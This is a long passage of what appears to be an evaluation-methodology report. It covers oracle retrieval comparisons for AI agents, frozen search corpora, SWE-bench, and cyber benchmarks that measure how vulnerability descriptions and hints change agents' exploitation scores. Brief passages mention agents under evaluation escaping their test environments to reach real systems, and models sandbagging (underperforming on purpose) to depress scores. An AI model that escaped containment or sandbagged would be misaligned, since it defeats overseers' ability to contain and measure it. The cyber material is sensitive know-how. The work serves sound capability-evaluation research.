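Search runs should use a frozen corpus, a saved set of documents that doesn't change, in an environment with no internet access. An evaluation can take days, and with live search, a page that appears partway through could help one condition and not another. Freezing the corpus also allows fair comparisons between search tools. *SAGE* (2026) tested an agent with three retrievers, modifying it to use only the retriever it was given and limiting it to ten rounds of searching. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) uses the BrowseComp-Plus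 documents to compare conventional retrievers with an agent that searches the same files using command-line tools.

Test conditions can differ even when agents share a corpus. In *T-Search*, all the agents searched the same documents with the same retriever and saw at most 512 tokens of text per result, but some kept limits from their original software. Such differences are reasonable when comparing finished products, but an oracle comparison tests one agent against itself, so there is no reason to let these limits vary.

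Freezing the corpus also lets evaluators remove leaked answers before the run. Deleting pages isn't enough, because web addresses can also reveal the benchmark. Evaluators can replace the addresses with identifiers that lead to local copies, as in *T-Search*. Qin and Xie saved each software project as it stood before programmers fixed the problem. They also checked that no query contained the fix, its identifier or the exact location of a gold file.

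Avoiding the live web also helps contain the agents being tested. CSIS reports that in 2026, agents under evaluation escaped their test environments and reached real systems. A search tool that reads only a local collection needs no internet connection, so evaluators can cut the connection instead of relying on instructions telling agents to stay within bounds. They still need to secure the machines inside the closed environment.

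Cutting the internet connection can make some tasks impossible. In the joint exercise, one puzzle required an online file that the agents couldn't download, though Seah and colleagues confirmed it was available through an ordinary browser. Both models failed all ten attempts. Across the InterCode puzzles, a keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files and timeouts, in 13% of one model's failed runs and 40% of the other's. A broken task can fail in every condition, lowering the oracle score along with the others. Before the evaluation starts, someone should complete each task inside the closed environment using only what is available there.

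The frozen corpus has to contain all the gold documents, or the search run can't find them. It should also contain plenty of other material. A collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web, so the right page may be easier to find, but the collection may also lack useful pages that a live search would find. The search score on the frozen corpus may therefore be higher or lower than it would be on the live web.

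### An example with 50 tasks

Suppose evaluators run a model on 50 tasks, with one attempt per task in each condition, and it solves 10 (20%) closed-book, 18 (36%) with search and 30 (60%) with the gold documents.

The retrieval gap is 60 − 36 = 24 percentage points, or 12 tasks. Search adds 16 points to the closed-book score and the gold documents add 40, so search provides 16 ÷ 40, or 40%, of the benefit of the gold documents. Even with the gold documents, the model fails 20 tasks, or 40%.

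To see what lies behind the gap, the evaluators need to compare the results task by task:

| | Solved with oracle | Not solved with oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solved with search** | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| **Not solved with search** | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| **Total** | 30 | 20 | 50 |

With the gold documents, the agent solved 15 tasks that it had failed with search but failed 3 that it had solved with search, which accounts for the gap of 12. It failed 17 tasks in both conditions.

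With one attempt per condition, some of these differences may be luck. In the joint exercise, two models attempted each of 79 InterCode puzzles ten times. One model had both successes and failures on 45 of the puzzles, and the other did on 39. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty about the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts per condition, with confidence intervals around the scores, would be a sensible improvement. If the evaluators can't repeat every task, they should start by rerunning, in both conditions, the 3 tasks that only the search run solved. They can then read the logs to see whether the agent had found a document that was more useful than the gold ones.

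## When the oracle score is an upper bound and when it is not

In the 50-task example, the agent used search to solve 3 tasks that it failed when given the gold documents. If that wasn't luck, the oracle score isn't an upper bound.

The argument that the oracle score should be an upper bound comes from decision theory. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. It follows that an ideal decision-maker never does worse on average with more information, provided that reading it uses no resources, because the decision-maker can ignore whatever doesn't help.

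Suppose someone repairing the calendar script doesn't know whether the date goes before or after the program's name. Without a manual, they guess and are right half the time. With the faketime page, they are right every time. If they get the manual for an image editor instead, they can put it aside and guess, so they are still right half the time. In general:

average, over the documents that might arrive, of the best expected score after reading ≥ best expected score without reading

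The left side can't be smaller because a reader can always make the same choice whatever the document contains. This holds only on average, so the left side can still be smaller by chance on a particular set of 50 tasks.

The oracle score caps the search score only if the agent in the oracle run has access to everything that the agent in the search run could find. Evaluators can try to build a gold set so complete that no search could add to it, but its completeness is hard to verify. Leaving the search tool in place during the oracle run is easier. An ideal agent could then ignore the gold documents and search as before, so it would do at least as well as in the search run even if the gold set had gaps.

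### What has to hold for a language model

A language model isn't an ideal decision-maker, so the argument applies to it only under certain conditions. The model has to use the documents well and ignore anything in them that doesn't help. The gold set has to be complete. The agent has to keep its other tools, and the oracle run must not block any other way of solving the task.

Gold documents usually describe one method, and an agent that has them may never look for another. On CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, one agent did better without a description of the flaw than with one. Marking that accepts only the documented method can also rule out other methods.

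An experiment with a different evaluation method shows how much other routes can matter. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) proposed the milestone method for tasks that an agent almost never completes. Evaluators divide the task into steps, start the agent at each step as though it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared these estimates with the results of 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks. When they counted a run as a success only if the agent passed every step in order, the estimate was consistent with the true success rate on nine tasks. When they counted every run that ended with the right answer, the estimate was consistent with the true rate on only three tasks and too low on the others. They attribute the shortfall to successful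 routes that the predefined steps left out, even though they had chosen highly sequential tasks.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, derive a true upper limit from tests of separate steps, but they have to assume that no alternative route exists and that the agent's chance of success at each step is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened up to that point. The test checks neither assumption. An oracle run also starts the agent from a prepared state, so evaluators have to defend similar assumptions with other evidence, such as attempts by experts to solve the task without the gold documents.

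### Agents that beat the SWE-bench oracle

In SWE-bench, several of the conditions fail together. Jimenez and colleagues collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, a model had to write a patch (a set of changes to the code), and they ran the project's own tests to check whether it worked. In the search condition, they used BM25 to retrieve code files for the model, with the text of the report or request as the query. In the oracle condition, they gave the model the files that programmers had edited to solve the problem. They also tried a shortened oracle, which kept only the edited lines and the 15 lines on either side.

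The first three rows of the table come from their tests. The last comes from an agent that had to find the files itself.

| Set-up | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Files chosen by BM25 | 1.96% | 3.79% |
| Oracle, whole files | 4.8% | – |
| Oracle, edited regions only | 5.93% | 9.39% |
| SWE-agent, no files supplied | – | 10.46% |

In 2023, Claude 2 scored 4.8% with the whole-file oracle but higher when it saw less of the same files, so the whole-file score was not an upper bound on its performance with perfect retrieval. Jimenez and colleagues attribute the difference to models being distracted by surrounding code. It could also arise because the shortened files reveal where to make the change.

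Their BM25 runs give clearer evidence of distraction. When they raised the limit on supplied text from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, the average share of the oracle files that reached the model rose from 30% to 51%, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. An ideal reader could have ignored the extra files and lost nothing.

Agents passed the oracle figures the following year. Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* reported a score of 13.86% for an agent that had no help finding the files, and compared it with 4.8% for models that did. Cognition tested Devin on a random quarter of the tasks, so the two figures don't cover the same set. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues ran their agent on all 2,294 tasks in *SWE-agent* (2024). It solved 286 tasks, or 12.47%, with GPT-4 Turbo and 10.46% with Claude 3 Opus. The Claude 3 Opus result is the fairest comparison because the oracle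 run used the same model. The agent beat the shortened oracle by about 25 tasks without being told which files or lines to edit.

The models in the oracle runs wrote a single patch without running any code, while SWE-agent could search the project, open files, make an edit, run the program and try again if something broke. It could also read files outside the gold set, which Jimenez and colleagues had warned might not contain all the code needed to understand a problem. Their oracle score was a reasonable estimate of what better retrieval could do for a model that writes one patch and stops. A ceiling for SWE-agent would have required giving the gold set to SWE-agent itself.

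Even with the tools kept in place, the oracle score may not be an upper bound, because a tool can also make an agent worse. Yang and colleagues tested versions of SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 of the tasks. Without special search commands, the agent solved 15.7%. With commands that listed matching files in a short summary, it solved 18.0%. With commands that showed the matches one at a time, it solved 12.0%, because it tended to go through every match until it had used up its budget or its context window. Showing the agent whole files instead of 100 lines at a time also lowered its score, from 18.0% to 12.7%.

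Evaluators should therefore try the oracle run with and without the search tool on a few representative tasks. If the agent does better without the tool, the ideal decision-maker argument fails in that case, and evaluators should run the full set both ways.

### Newer tests of the bound

Current models cope better with long inputs than the outdated SWE-bench models did, but ordinary retrieval can still match an oracle. Andreev (2026), in *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width*, tested Grok 4.3 on 89 questions about long group conversations. In the ordinary condition, a memory system turned the conversations into short event records, then retrieved the records and original messages that seemed relevant to each question. In the oracle condition, the model always received every message containing the evidence, along with other messages from the same conversation. Andreev varied how much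 text the model received in both conditions.

| Text supplied | Ordinary retrieval | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Gold messages only | – | 69.66% |
| Up to 4,000 tokens | 60.67% | 66.29% |
| Up to 8,000 tokens | 64.04% | 68.54% |
| Up to 16,000 tokens | 69.66% | 67.42% |
| Up to 32,000 tokens | 67.42% | 73.03% |
| Everything available | 69.66% | 74.16% |

At 16,000 tokens, ordinary retrieval led by two questions, 62 to 60. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.73), so it doesn't show that retrieval was better, only that an oracle's lead can disappear. Andreev concludes that guaranteed evidence is "not a strict Accuracy upper bound" at every amount of text.

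The oracle scores also differed from each other. The model answered 62 questions with the gold messages alone and 66 when it received them within the full archive of about 70,000 tokens. That difference wasn't statistically significant either, and 89 questions are too few to detect a modest effect. But we would expect such a difference if the surrounding conversation helped the model interpret the evidence. An evaluator who supplied only the gold messages would have reported a ceiling of 62, which the same model exceeded when it received the same evidence within the full archive.

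A much larger test supports the bound. For *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people write questions about PDF documents and mark the pages that support each answer (the gold pages). They tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,452 of the questions. Every model scored 2 to 19 points higher with the gold pages than with three retrieved pages, and every model also scored higher with the gold pages than with the whole document. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.7% with the gold pages, 74.9% with retrieved pages and 79.1% with the whole document.

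An ideal reader would do at least as well with the whole document as with a few pages from it. The strongest models came fairly close, losing 2 to 5 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 24. Some of the loss may have come from the set-up, because the models read documents longer than eight pages in batches and then combined their findings.

Sourati and colleagues also compared the gold pages with more elaborate systems that search a document in several rounds or divide the work among several agents. All of them used GPT-5.4. The gold pages scored highest, at 78.8%, but their lead over the next best, SimpleDoc at 77.9%, is too small to be sure of. Compared with simple retrieval, the gold pages gained 4.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 6.2) and SimpleDoc gained 3.5 (1.4 to 5.7).

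On questions about charts, the model scored 1.6 points lower with the gold pages than with simple retrieval. The chart documents have only one page each, so the model received the same page with the same prompt in both conditions, and the difference is probably variation between runs. Evaluators can deliberately include some tasks on which the search and oracle conditions are identical, and use any difference in scores on those tasks as a rough estimate of the noise in the rest.

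Even when no search could find better documents than the gold ones, a model might score higher if the same documents were presented differently. When Sourati and colleagues added human-made transcripts of the relevant tables to the gold pages, GPT-5.4's accuracy on table questions rose by 13.2 points. On tables from financial reports, it rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. The transcripts helped the model find the right table on the page as well as read it, so these gains don't measure reading alone. But a system that transcribed tables accurately could beat the gold-page score without finding any new pages. Evaluators should supply gold documents in the form that the model reads best, which for a scanned table probably means adding a checked transcript.

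The bound probably held in VELD-QA because the annotators wrote each question from the pages they marked. Those pages therefore contained nearly everything needed to answer it, and an agent could do little except read them. Dangerous-capability tasks are more like SWE-bench, because an agent may succeed in several ways and often has to run something, look at the result and adjust. Evaluators should expect some tasks that the agent solves only without the gold documents.

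### The combined ceiling

If the agent solves tasks in the search run that it fails in the oracle run, evaluators can correct the ceiling by using the share of tasks that the agent solved in at least one condition. This combined ceiling is never lower than the score in any single condition. In the 50-task example, the agent solved 30 tasks with the gold documents and another 3 with search. If it solved no others in the closed-book run, the combined ceiling is 33 of 50, or 66%, compared with 60% for the oracle alone.

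However, the agent has now had two attempts at each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which analyses ten runs on each of 500 tasks, calls the chance of solving a task at least once in several attempts an "optimistic bound" on capability.

To see how much a second attempt can add, suppose that with the gold documents the agent always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves 10, and has an even chance on each of the other 20. On average, it solves 30 tasks in one oracle run and 35 across two, because it fails an even-chance task twice only a quarter of the time. The combined ceiling of 33 would then be lower than the score from repeating the oracle run.

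Evaluators should therefore compare the combined ceiling with the share of tasks solved in at least one of two oracle attempts. For a single task, let *o* be the chance of success with the gold documents and *s* the chance with search. If the attempts are independent, the advantage of using one attempt in each condition over using two oracle attempts is:

[1 − (1 − o)(1 − s)] − [1 − (1 − o)²] = (1 − o)(s − o)

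The mixed pair does better than two oracle attempts only if search works better than the gold documents on that task. The advantage can be large when the gold documents rarely work. If *o* is 10% and *s* is 60%, the mixed pair succeeds 64% of the time and two oracle attempts succeed 19% of the time, a difference of 45 points.

If the mixed pair solves clearly more of the 50 tasks than two oracle attempts, the gold documents are making some tasks harder for the agent. The evaluators should find those tasks, improve the documents if they can, and keep the combined ceiling. If two oracle attempts do as well or better, luck may explain the 3 extra tasks, and the two-attempt oracle score is the better ceiling. In either case, the evaluators should report the number of attempts alongside the ceiling.

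The combined ceiling also rises as evaluators add conditions. Andreev ran 22 conditions, and the model answered 74 of the 89 questions (83%) correctly in at least one of them, compared with 66 in the best single condition. Some of the extra correct answers may reflect better combinations of text, but others are probably lucky. A user also couldn't have benefited from all 74 without knowing which of the 22 answers to each question to trust. A combined ceiling is most realistic when a user can easily tell that an attempt has worked, such as by checking whether a script opens the calendar on the right date.

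### What a valid bound leaves out

Even a valid bound covers only retrieval, so other improvements, such as a better scaffold, can still raise the score above it. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% of their 300 SWE-bench tasks with an ordinary Linux command line and 18.0% with SWE-agent's commands for finding and editing code.

Fine-tuning, which means further training a model on examples of a particular kind of work, can have a larger effect. Jimenez and colleagues found that the original CodeLlama models couldn't follow the SWE-bench instructions and typically produced placeholders or unrelated code. They fine-tuned two of these models on real software fixes, and the larger one then solved 91 tasks with the oracle files, not far below Claude 2's 110. An oracle run on the original model would not have shown that this was possible.

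When BM25 chose the files, the fine-tuned model solved only 0.70% of the tasks, or about 16. Its training examples had always contained exactly the files that needed editing, so it had learned to edit every file it received. Evaluators who fine-tune a model for an oracle comparison should include ordinary search results in the training examples. Otherwise the model may do badly in the search run for reasons that have little to do with the search tool, and the retrieval gap will be too wide.

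More attempts can also take an agent past the ceiling, and how far depends on what it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task with *k* steps and a small chance *p* of success on each try at a step. After *B* tries in total, the chance of having finished the task is approximately:

- *B* × *p*^*k*, if every failure sends the agent back to the start
- (*B* × *p*)^*k* ÷ *k*!, if the agent keeps the steps it has completed

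If a task has two steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per try, an agent that has to start over on each try has about a 0.01% chance of finishing within 100 tries. An agent that keeps its progress has about a 0.5% chance, which is 50 times higher.

The same difference affects what evaluators can conclude from a run of failures. Suppose they test each of four steps ten times and see no successes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that, under their assumptions, evaluators can then claim with 97.5% confidence that an agent that always has to start again has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 tries. If the agent keeps its progress, the same evidence supports the claim for only 10 tries. An oracle score of zero therefore gives little reassurance about an attacker who can save partial results and continue from them.

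Refusals and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) can make the oracle score too low to serve as an upper bound. Supplying documents does not prevent sandbagging. A model that sandbags in every condition would show almost no retrieval gap, just like a model that lacks the skill, so evaluators need separate tests for sandbagging.

Some methods try to remove more of these limits by giving the agent human help. Phuong and colleagues proposed one called expert best-of-N for steps that the agent can't complete alone. At each point, the model generates several next actions, and the evaluators rank them from most to least probable under the model. An expert then picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. As with oracle retrieval, the evaluators supply something the agent might not have found and see how far the agent gets with it.

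The difference is in how they use the result. An oracle score includes the effect of the help and serves as an upper estimate, whereas expert best-of-N tries to subtract the help and estimate how often the agent would succeed alone. If the expert picks the *i*-th action on the list, the method multiplies the estimate by:

1 ÷ (*i* × (*i* + 1))

Picking the first action gives a factor of 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. The factor is never higher than 1/2, even at a step where almost any action would work. If a task takes ten easy steps and the agent gets each one right on the first try, the estimate is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%, although the agent might succeed every time without help.

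Højmark and colleagues tested the method on the same ten tasks as the milestone method. The estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the agent's actual success rates. Højmark and colleagues argue that the correct factor would compare how likely the model was to take the action by itself with how likely the expert was to choose it. That factor would be close to 1 at an easy step.

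Evaluators who lower an oracle score to account for hints in the gold documents could make the same mistake. They should check the size of any adjustment on tasks that the agent sometimes solves without help, where they can measure the true success rate.

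## What supplied information does to cyber scores

Many cyber benchmarks run something close to an oracle retrieval comparison, though few use the term. They test an agent with little information about a flaw, then again with a public description, a patch or a list of weak points. Different benchmarks call this extra information a "one-day setting", a "difficulty level" or "ground-truth injection". Evaluators can read the results as oracle comparisons only if a real attacker could have looked up the same information and the benchmark scores both conditions the same way.

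### With and without the public description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws in websites, Python packages and other open-source software. Fourteen of the flaws came from CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and one came from an academic paper. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when given the public description of each flaw, and one (7%) without it.

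The 87% is the share of flaws that the agent exploited in at least one of five attempts. A single attempt with the description worked 40% of the time on average. The agent could search the web, so the 7% is closer to a search score than to a closed-book score, although a search engine helps little when the agent doesn't know which flaw to look up.

The experiment included too few flaws to show whether the description helped GPT-4 only by identifying the flaw or also by helping to exploit it. Without the description, GPT-4 correctly identified 5 of the 15 flaws in at least one attempt but exploited only one of those 5, which seems to suggest that the description also helped with exploitation. However, GPT-4 may have identified each flaw in only one of its five attempts. At a 40% success rate, those five attempts would be expected to produce two successes, which is close to the one observed.

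The scaffold may also account for part of the gap. Without the description, the agent typically settled on one type of attack and tried variations of it without considering other types. Fang and colleagues suggest that a planning module or helper agents would help with this. The agent would then score higher without the description, which would narrow the gap even if retrieval had not improved.

Fang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and eight open models with the descriptions, and all nine scored zero. An evaluator who tested only those models would have found no retrieval gap, because they couldn't do the work that follows the lookup. Even with the descriptions, GPT-4 failed to exploit two flaws. One was in a web application that the agent couldn't navigate. The other had a detailed description in Chinese, which may have confused the agent because its instructions were in English. A translated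 description would have tested the ceiling more fairly.

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, ran a similar comparison on 40 flaws in web applications, all rated critical. They tested three agents built on GPT-4o, with five attempts per task. In the zero-day setting, the agent got the application's address and a list of goals. In the one-day setting, it also got the description from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The best scores were 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting. (The paper's introduction attaches the 13% to the one-day setting, but its results section and conclusion both give it as the zero-day score.)

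These are the best scores in each setting, and they may not belong to the same agent. One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better without the description than with it. Its score with the description must therefore have been below 13%, so another agent achieved the 25%. Subtracting one best score from the other could mix the effect of the description with the difference between two agents, so an oracle comparison needs both scores for each agent.

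AutoGPT's reversal comes from how the benchmark marks success. The grader accepts any of eight outcomes, such as logging in as the administrator, and doesn't check which flaw led to it. Zhu and colleagues read AutoGPT's logs and found that when it wasn't given the description, it sometimes discovered and exploited an easier flaw than the one described. In a payroll application, for example, the description concerned a flaw in one page, but AutoGPT got in through a flaw in the login form.

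An agent with the description may concentrate on the harder flaw and miss the easy one, so CVE-Bench's one-day score is not an upper bound on its zero-day score. A gold document that describes only one route to the solution creates the same problem. AutoGPT's unexpected successes matter for risk assessment, since an attacker can use any flaw that works, but they distort a measurement of the description's effect. Evaluators can serve both purposes by recording, for each run, whether the agent exploited the target flaw and whether it exploited any flaw at all.

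### CyberGym's four levels

In *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the agent has to crash the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. The benchmark has more steps between no information and almost everything, with four levels that each add material to the one before. The scores below are for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, in the OpenHands scaffold.

| Level | What the agent receives | Tasks solved |
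|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source code of the flawed version | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also the crash report from a known working input | 13.1% |
| 3 | Also the patch and the repaired source code | 17.1% |

The description nearly tripled the score, and the full set of materials multiplied it by almost five. Even so, GPT-4.1 failed more than four-fifths of the tasks at level 3. Much of the difficulty lay in constructing the input, because a patch shows the agent where the flaw is, but the agent still has to build a valid file that reaches it. At level 1, GPT-4.1 solved fewer than 8% of the tasks whose known working input was longer than 100 bytes, and those tasks make up 65.7% of the benchmark.

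The 5.9-point difference between level 0 and level 1 reflects both the value of the description and the effect of telling the agent which flaw counts. At level 0, the agent may look for any flaw, but it scores only if its input crashes the flawed version and leaves the repaired version running. If it finds a flaw that the patch didn't fix, both versions crash and the run counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues found that agents at level 0 explored more widely and therefore produced slightly more crashes in the repaired versions than agents with more information did.

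Zhu and colleagues' grader has the opposite bias, since it gives credit for every flaw. A version of CyberGym in Inspect Evals, a public test collection, avoids choosing between the two approaches by using one measure for working inputs and another for inputs that also affect the repaired program. Its agents have no internet access, so they can't install extra tools or look anything up.

The right level to use as a ceiling is debatable. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1 and calls it the most realistic, arguing that a developer sorting through bug reports has the code and a description but must work out the triggering input. It also argues that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. Wang and colleagues consider level 3 a realistic one-day setting, because attackers routinely study patches to work out what was fixed.

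Both are right about the person they have in mind. A developer who receives a bug report has no patch yet, while an attacker who targets slow updaters already has one. The attacker matters more when evaluating dangerous capabilities, which favours level 3 over level 1. But level 3 also includes the crash report from level 2, which Wang and colleagues obtained by running a known working input, and the attacker is still trying to create such an input. A fair one-day ceiling would supply the description and the patch but not the crash report. None of the four levels does this, so the value of the patch alone is unknown.

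The level 1 description also differs somewhat from what an outsider would read. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the message attached to the fix, removing any mention of how the bug was fixed. In an open-source project, someone who can read that message can usually read the fix too. Level 1 therefore gives a one-day attacker less information than they would really have, although many public advisories contain only a short text.

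### Separating finding a flaw from exploiting it

A run without supplied information can fail because the agent never identifies the flaw or because it can't exploit the flaw it identified. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, tried to measure the two steps separately. They tested five open-source agent frameworks for penetration testing, with Gemini 3 Pro as the model, on 50 web targets with known flaws.

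In the first phase, the agent had to examine the target and name the flaw by its CVE identifier. If it failed, the researchers put the correct identifier in the prompt. They call this ground-truth injection. In the second phase, the agent had to exploit the flaw. Yu and colleagues ran the whole procedure with and without a knowledge base of verified templates for attacks. The best framework, Hexstrike-AI, produced these results:

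| | Identified the flaw unaided | Exploited the flaw, after a correction where needed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the knowledge base | 27 of 50 (54%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| With the knowledge base | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |

The paper's abstract reports a success rate of up to 90.0% "with accurate vulnerability context" and an identification rate of about 50%. The 90% comes from the runs with the knowledge base and the 50% from the runs without it, so a reader could easily mistake the difference for the effect of naming the flaw. With the flaw named and no knowledge base, Hexstrike-AI exploited 66%. The other 24 percentage points came from the knowledge base's templates, which are much closer to a worked solution than to an advisory.

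When Hexstrike-AI had the knowledge base, naming the flaw could have added at most 10 points to its score. It identified 45 of the 50 flaws without being told, so the researchers needed to correct it on only 5, and the 10 points assume it then exploited all 5. Because the templates helped with identification as well as exploitation, an evaluator would need the runs without templates to measure the value of naming the flaw.

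The effect of the knowledge base was fairly stable. In a larger test on 70 targets, Yu and colleagues paired two frameworks with two models, and the knowledge base raised the share of flaws exploited by 20 to 23 points in all four pairings. All five frameworks also improved on the 50-target set, by 8 to 24 points. By contrast, removing a knowledge base often raised the scores of the systems that Peng and colleagues surveyed. Yu and colleagues prepared their knowledge base for the benchmark, so an ordinary collection of attack notes should help an agent less.

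### Why the two rates can't simply be subtracted

Yu and colleagues define their two measures as follows:

- Targeted vulnerability recall = flaws identified ÷ all targets
- Functional success rate = flaws exploited ÷ all targets that enter the second phase

The gain from naming the flaw is the share of targets on which the agent failed to identify the flaw but exploited it once it had the name. Subtracting the first figure from the second, which gives 66 − 54 = 12 points for Hexstrike-AI without the knowledge base, does not measure this gain, because an agent that identifies a flaw without help may still fail to exploit it.

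The two totals don't determine that share. Hexstrike-AI exploited 33 flaws but identified only 27, so the researchers must have named at least 6 of the flaws it exploited. It failed to identify 23, so the number could be as high as 23. The gain from naming is therefore between 12 points, the figure given by subtraction, and 46 points.

A further figure in the paper makes a better estimate possible for the five frameworks together. Without the knowledge base, Yu and colleagues counted 51 cases in which an agent failed to identify the flaw but exploited it after receiving the name. They report this alongside the results for the 50 targets. Assuming that the 51 cases come from those runs, five frameworks on 50 targets give 250 runs, and the rest of the table follows by arithmetic:

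| | Exploited | Not exploited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identified unaided** | 91 | 43 | 134 |
| **Named by the researchers** | 51 | 65 | 116 |
| **Total** | 142 | 108 | 250 |

Subtracting one measure from the other would suggest a gain of 8 runs out of 250 (3.2 points), but the table shows a gain of 51 runs (20.4 points). The table's figure may be somewhat too high, because an agent could break into a target without naming the flaw correctly, and the procedure doesn't count such a success in the first phase. A separate run with no correction would show whether it is too high.

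The table also shows that the flaws the agents missed were harder to exploit. Agents exploited 68% of the flaws they had identified themselves and 44% of those the researchers named. Perhaps a flaw with an unusual response is both harder to recognise and harder to attack. Whatever the reason, an evaluator can't assume that an agent with better search would exploit the newly found flaws as often as the ones it already finds.

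### Hints in realistic networks

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in conditions closer to a real attack. One set of tasks contains 110 flaws in 15 web applications. The other has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, most of them decoys. In these networks, the agent starts at an entry point and tries to take control of as much as it can.

Both sets have three levels of information. For the web applications, the agent gets only the address at level 0. At level 1 it learns which pages contain flaws, and at level 2 it also learns the type of each flaw. For the networks, it gets an entry point at level 0 and a map of the network at level 1. Level 2 adds specific known flaws and other hints, such as where someone has left login details.

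The strongest of the six agents was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. On the web applications, it exploited 16.1% of the flaws at level 0 and 33.0% with the more concrete hints. On the networks, its score rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. For most agents on the web tasks, being told which pages contained flaws helped most, raising the score by as much as 21.8 points. Also being told the type of flaw made a smaller and less consistent difference.

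The level 0 failures fit this pattern. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that lay two steps into an application and 11% of those that lay six steps in. An agent can't attack a page it never reaches, but a better search engine wouldn't necessarily help it get there. The missing information is often the layout of one particular installation, which the agent has to discover by exploring. The gap between the levels therefore comes partly from retrieval and partly from exploration, and evaluators can use only the retrieval part to estimate the effect of better retrieval.

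Liu and colleagues grade more strictly than CVE-Bench. They point out that a grader that checks only the outcome can't distinguish between two flaws of the same type, so theirs also checks whether the agent attacked the same page as the reference solution. This makes the levels easier to compare but excludes some real successes. While attempting the benchmark tasks, GPT-5.5 discovered a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, and received no credit. A level 0 score can therefore understate what an agent could do to a real application.

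Extra attempts produced much of the same improvement as hints. The level 0 figures are averages over three attempts. If a flaw counts as exploited when any of the three succeeds, GPT-5.5's level 0 score rises to 28.2% on the web applications and 43.9% on the networks, close to the hinted averages of 33.0% and 46.3%. Counting hinted attempts the same way would presumably give even higher scores. This matters to an assessor who plans for the hinted average as a ceiling, because an attacker without hints could come close to it by trying repeatedly.

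Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 of its network runs, and Liu and colleagues left those runs out of its score. With so few networks, leaving them out could easily have changed the average.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Fang and colleagues found an 80-point gap with GPT-4 in 2024, and Liu and colleagues found gaps of 17 and 15 points with GPT-5.5 in 2026. The tasks, hints, scaffolds and graders all changed between the two studies, so the smaller gaps don't show that supplied information has lost most of its value. GPT-5.5's scores with hints were also far below GPT-4's 87%, which left less room for a large gap. Measuring a trend would require testing an older and a newer model on the same tasks, with and without the same documents.

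Better evidence that agents now do more without documents comes from a test Wang and colleagues ran in addition to their benchmark. They gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the source code of 431 current open-source projects and no description of any flaw. Human reviewers confirmed 7 previously unknown flaws among GPT-4.1's results and 22 among GPT-5's, with 4 in common. GPT-5 ran with a high level of reasoning, so some of its lead may come from extra computation. But both models started with the same information, and no search could have returned a description of flaws that nobody had yet reported.

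Scores on CyberGym have risen sharply. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5 Cyber and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview on all 1,507 tasks. These shouldn't be read as scores without information, because CyberGym's main setting supplies a description. They do show that the models matter more than the documents. GPT-4.1 solved only 17.1% of the tasks with everything the benchmark could give it, so the level of information supplied can't explain the rise to 85.6%.

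The high scores also limit how much further documents could help. If GPT-5.5 Cyber solves 85.6% of the tasks at a given level, more information can raise its score by at most 14.4 points. The limit is probably lower, since Ding and Wu found mismatched materials or faulty repairs in more than a fifth of the tasks. A small gain from documents may therefore mean only that few solvable tasks are left. To measure the effect of documents on current models, evaluators need tasks that those models often fail.

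Training can also change a score by more than any of CyberGym's documents did. In *Feyospace-v1*, further training on security tasks raised the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 9.75% to 51.29% under the same test configuration. By comparison, GPT-4.1's score differed by 13.6 points across the full range of CyberGym's levels.

Some models may already score too high on capture-the-flag puzzles for an oracle run to show a retrieval gap. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) says that Claude Mythos Preview reportedly solves every Cybench puzzle on the first attempt without hints, while GPT-4o solved 12.5% two years earlier. The Mythos result is second-hand, and the model may have remembered some published solutions. But if the result is right, an oracle run on Cybench would show a gap of zero even if documents help the model on harder problems.

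GPT-5.5 scored 16.1% on unfamiliar web applications, far below a perfect score on Cybench. The web tasks leave out most of what the agent needs to know, while a puzzle normally comes with a defined target and a CyberGym task comes with the full source code. Source code gives the agent a lot of information that someone attacking another person's website may not have, so "without hints" means something different on each benchmark. Liu and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may need the hints less.

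### When the bound is fair

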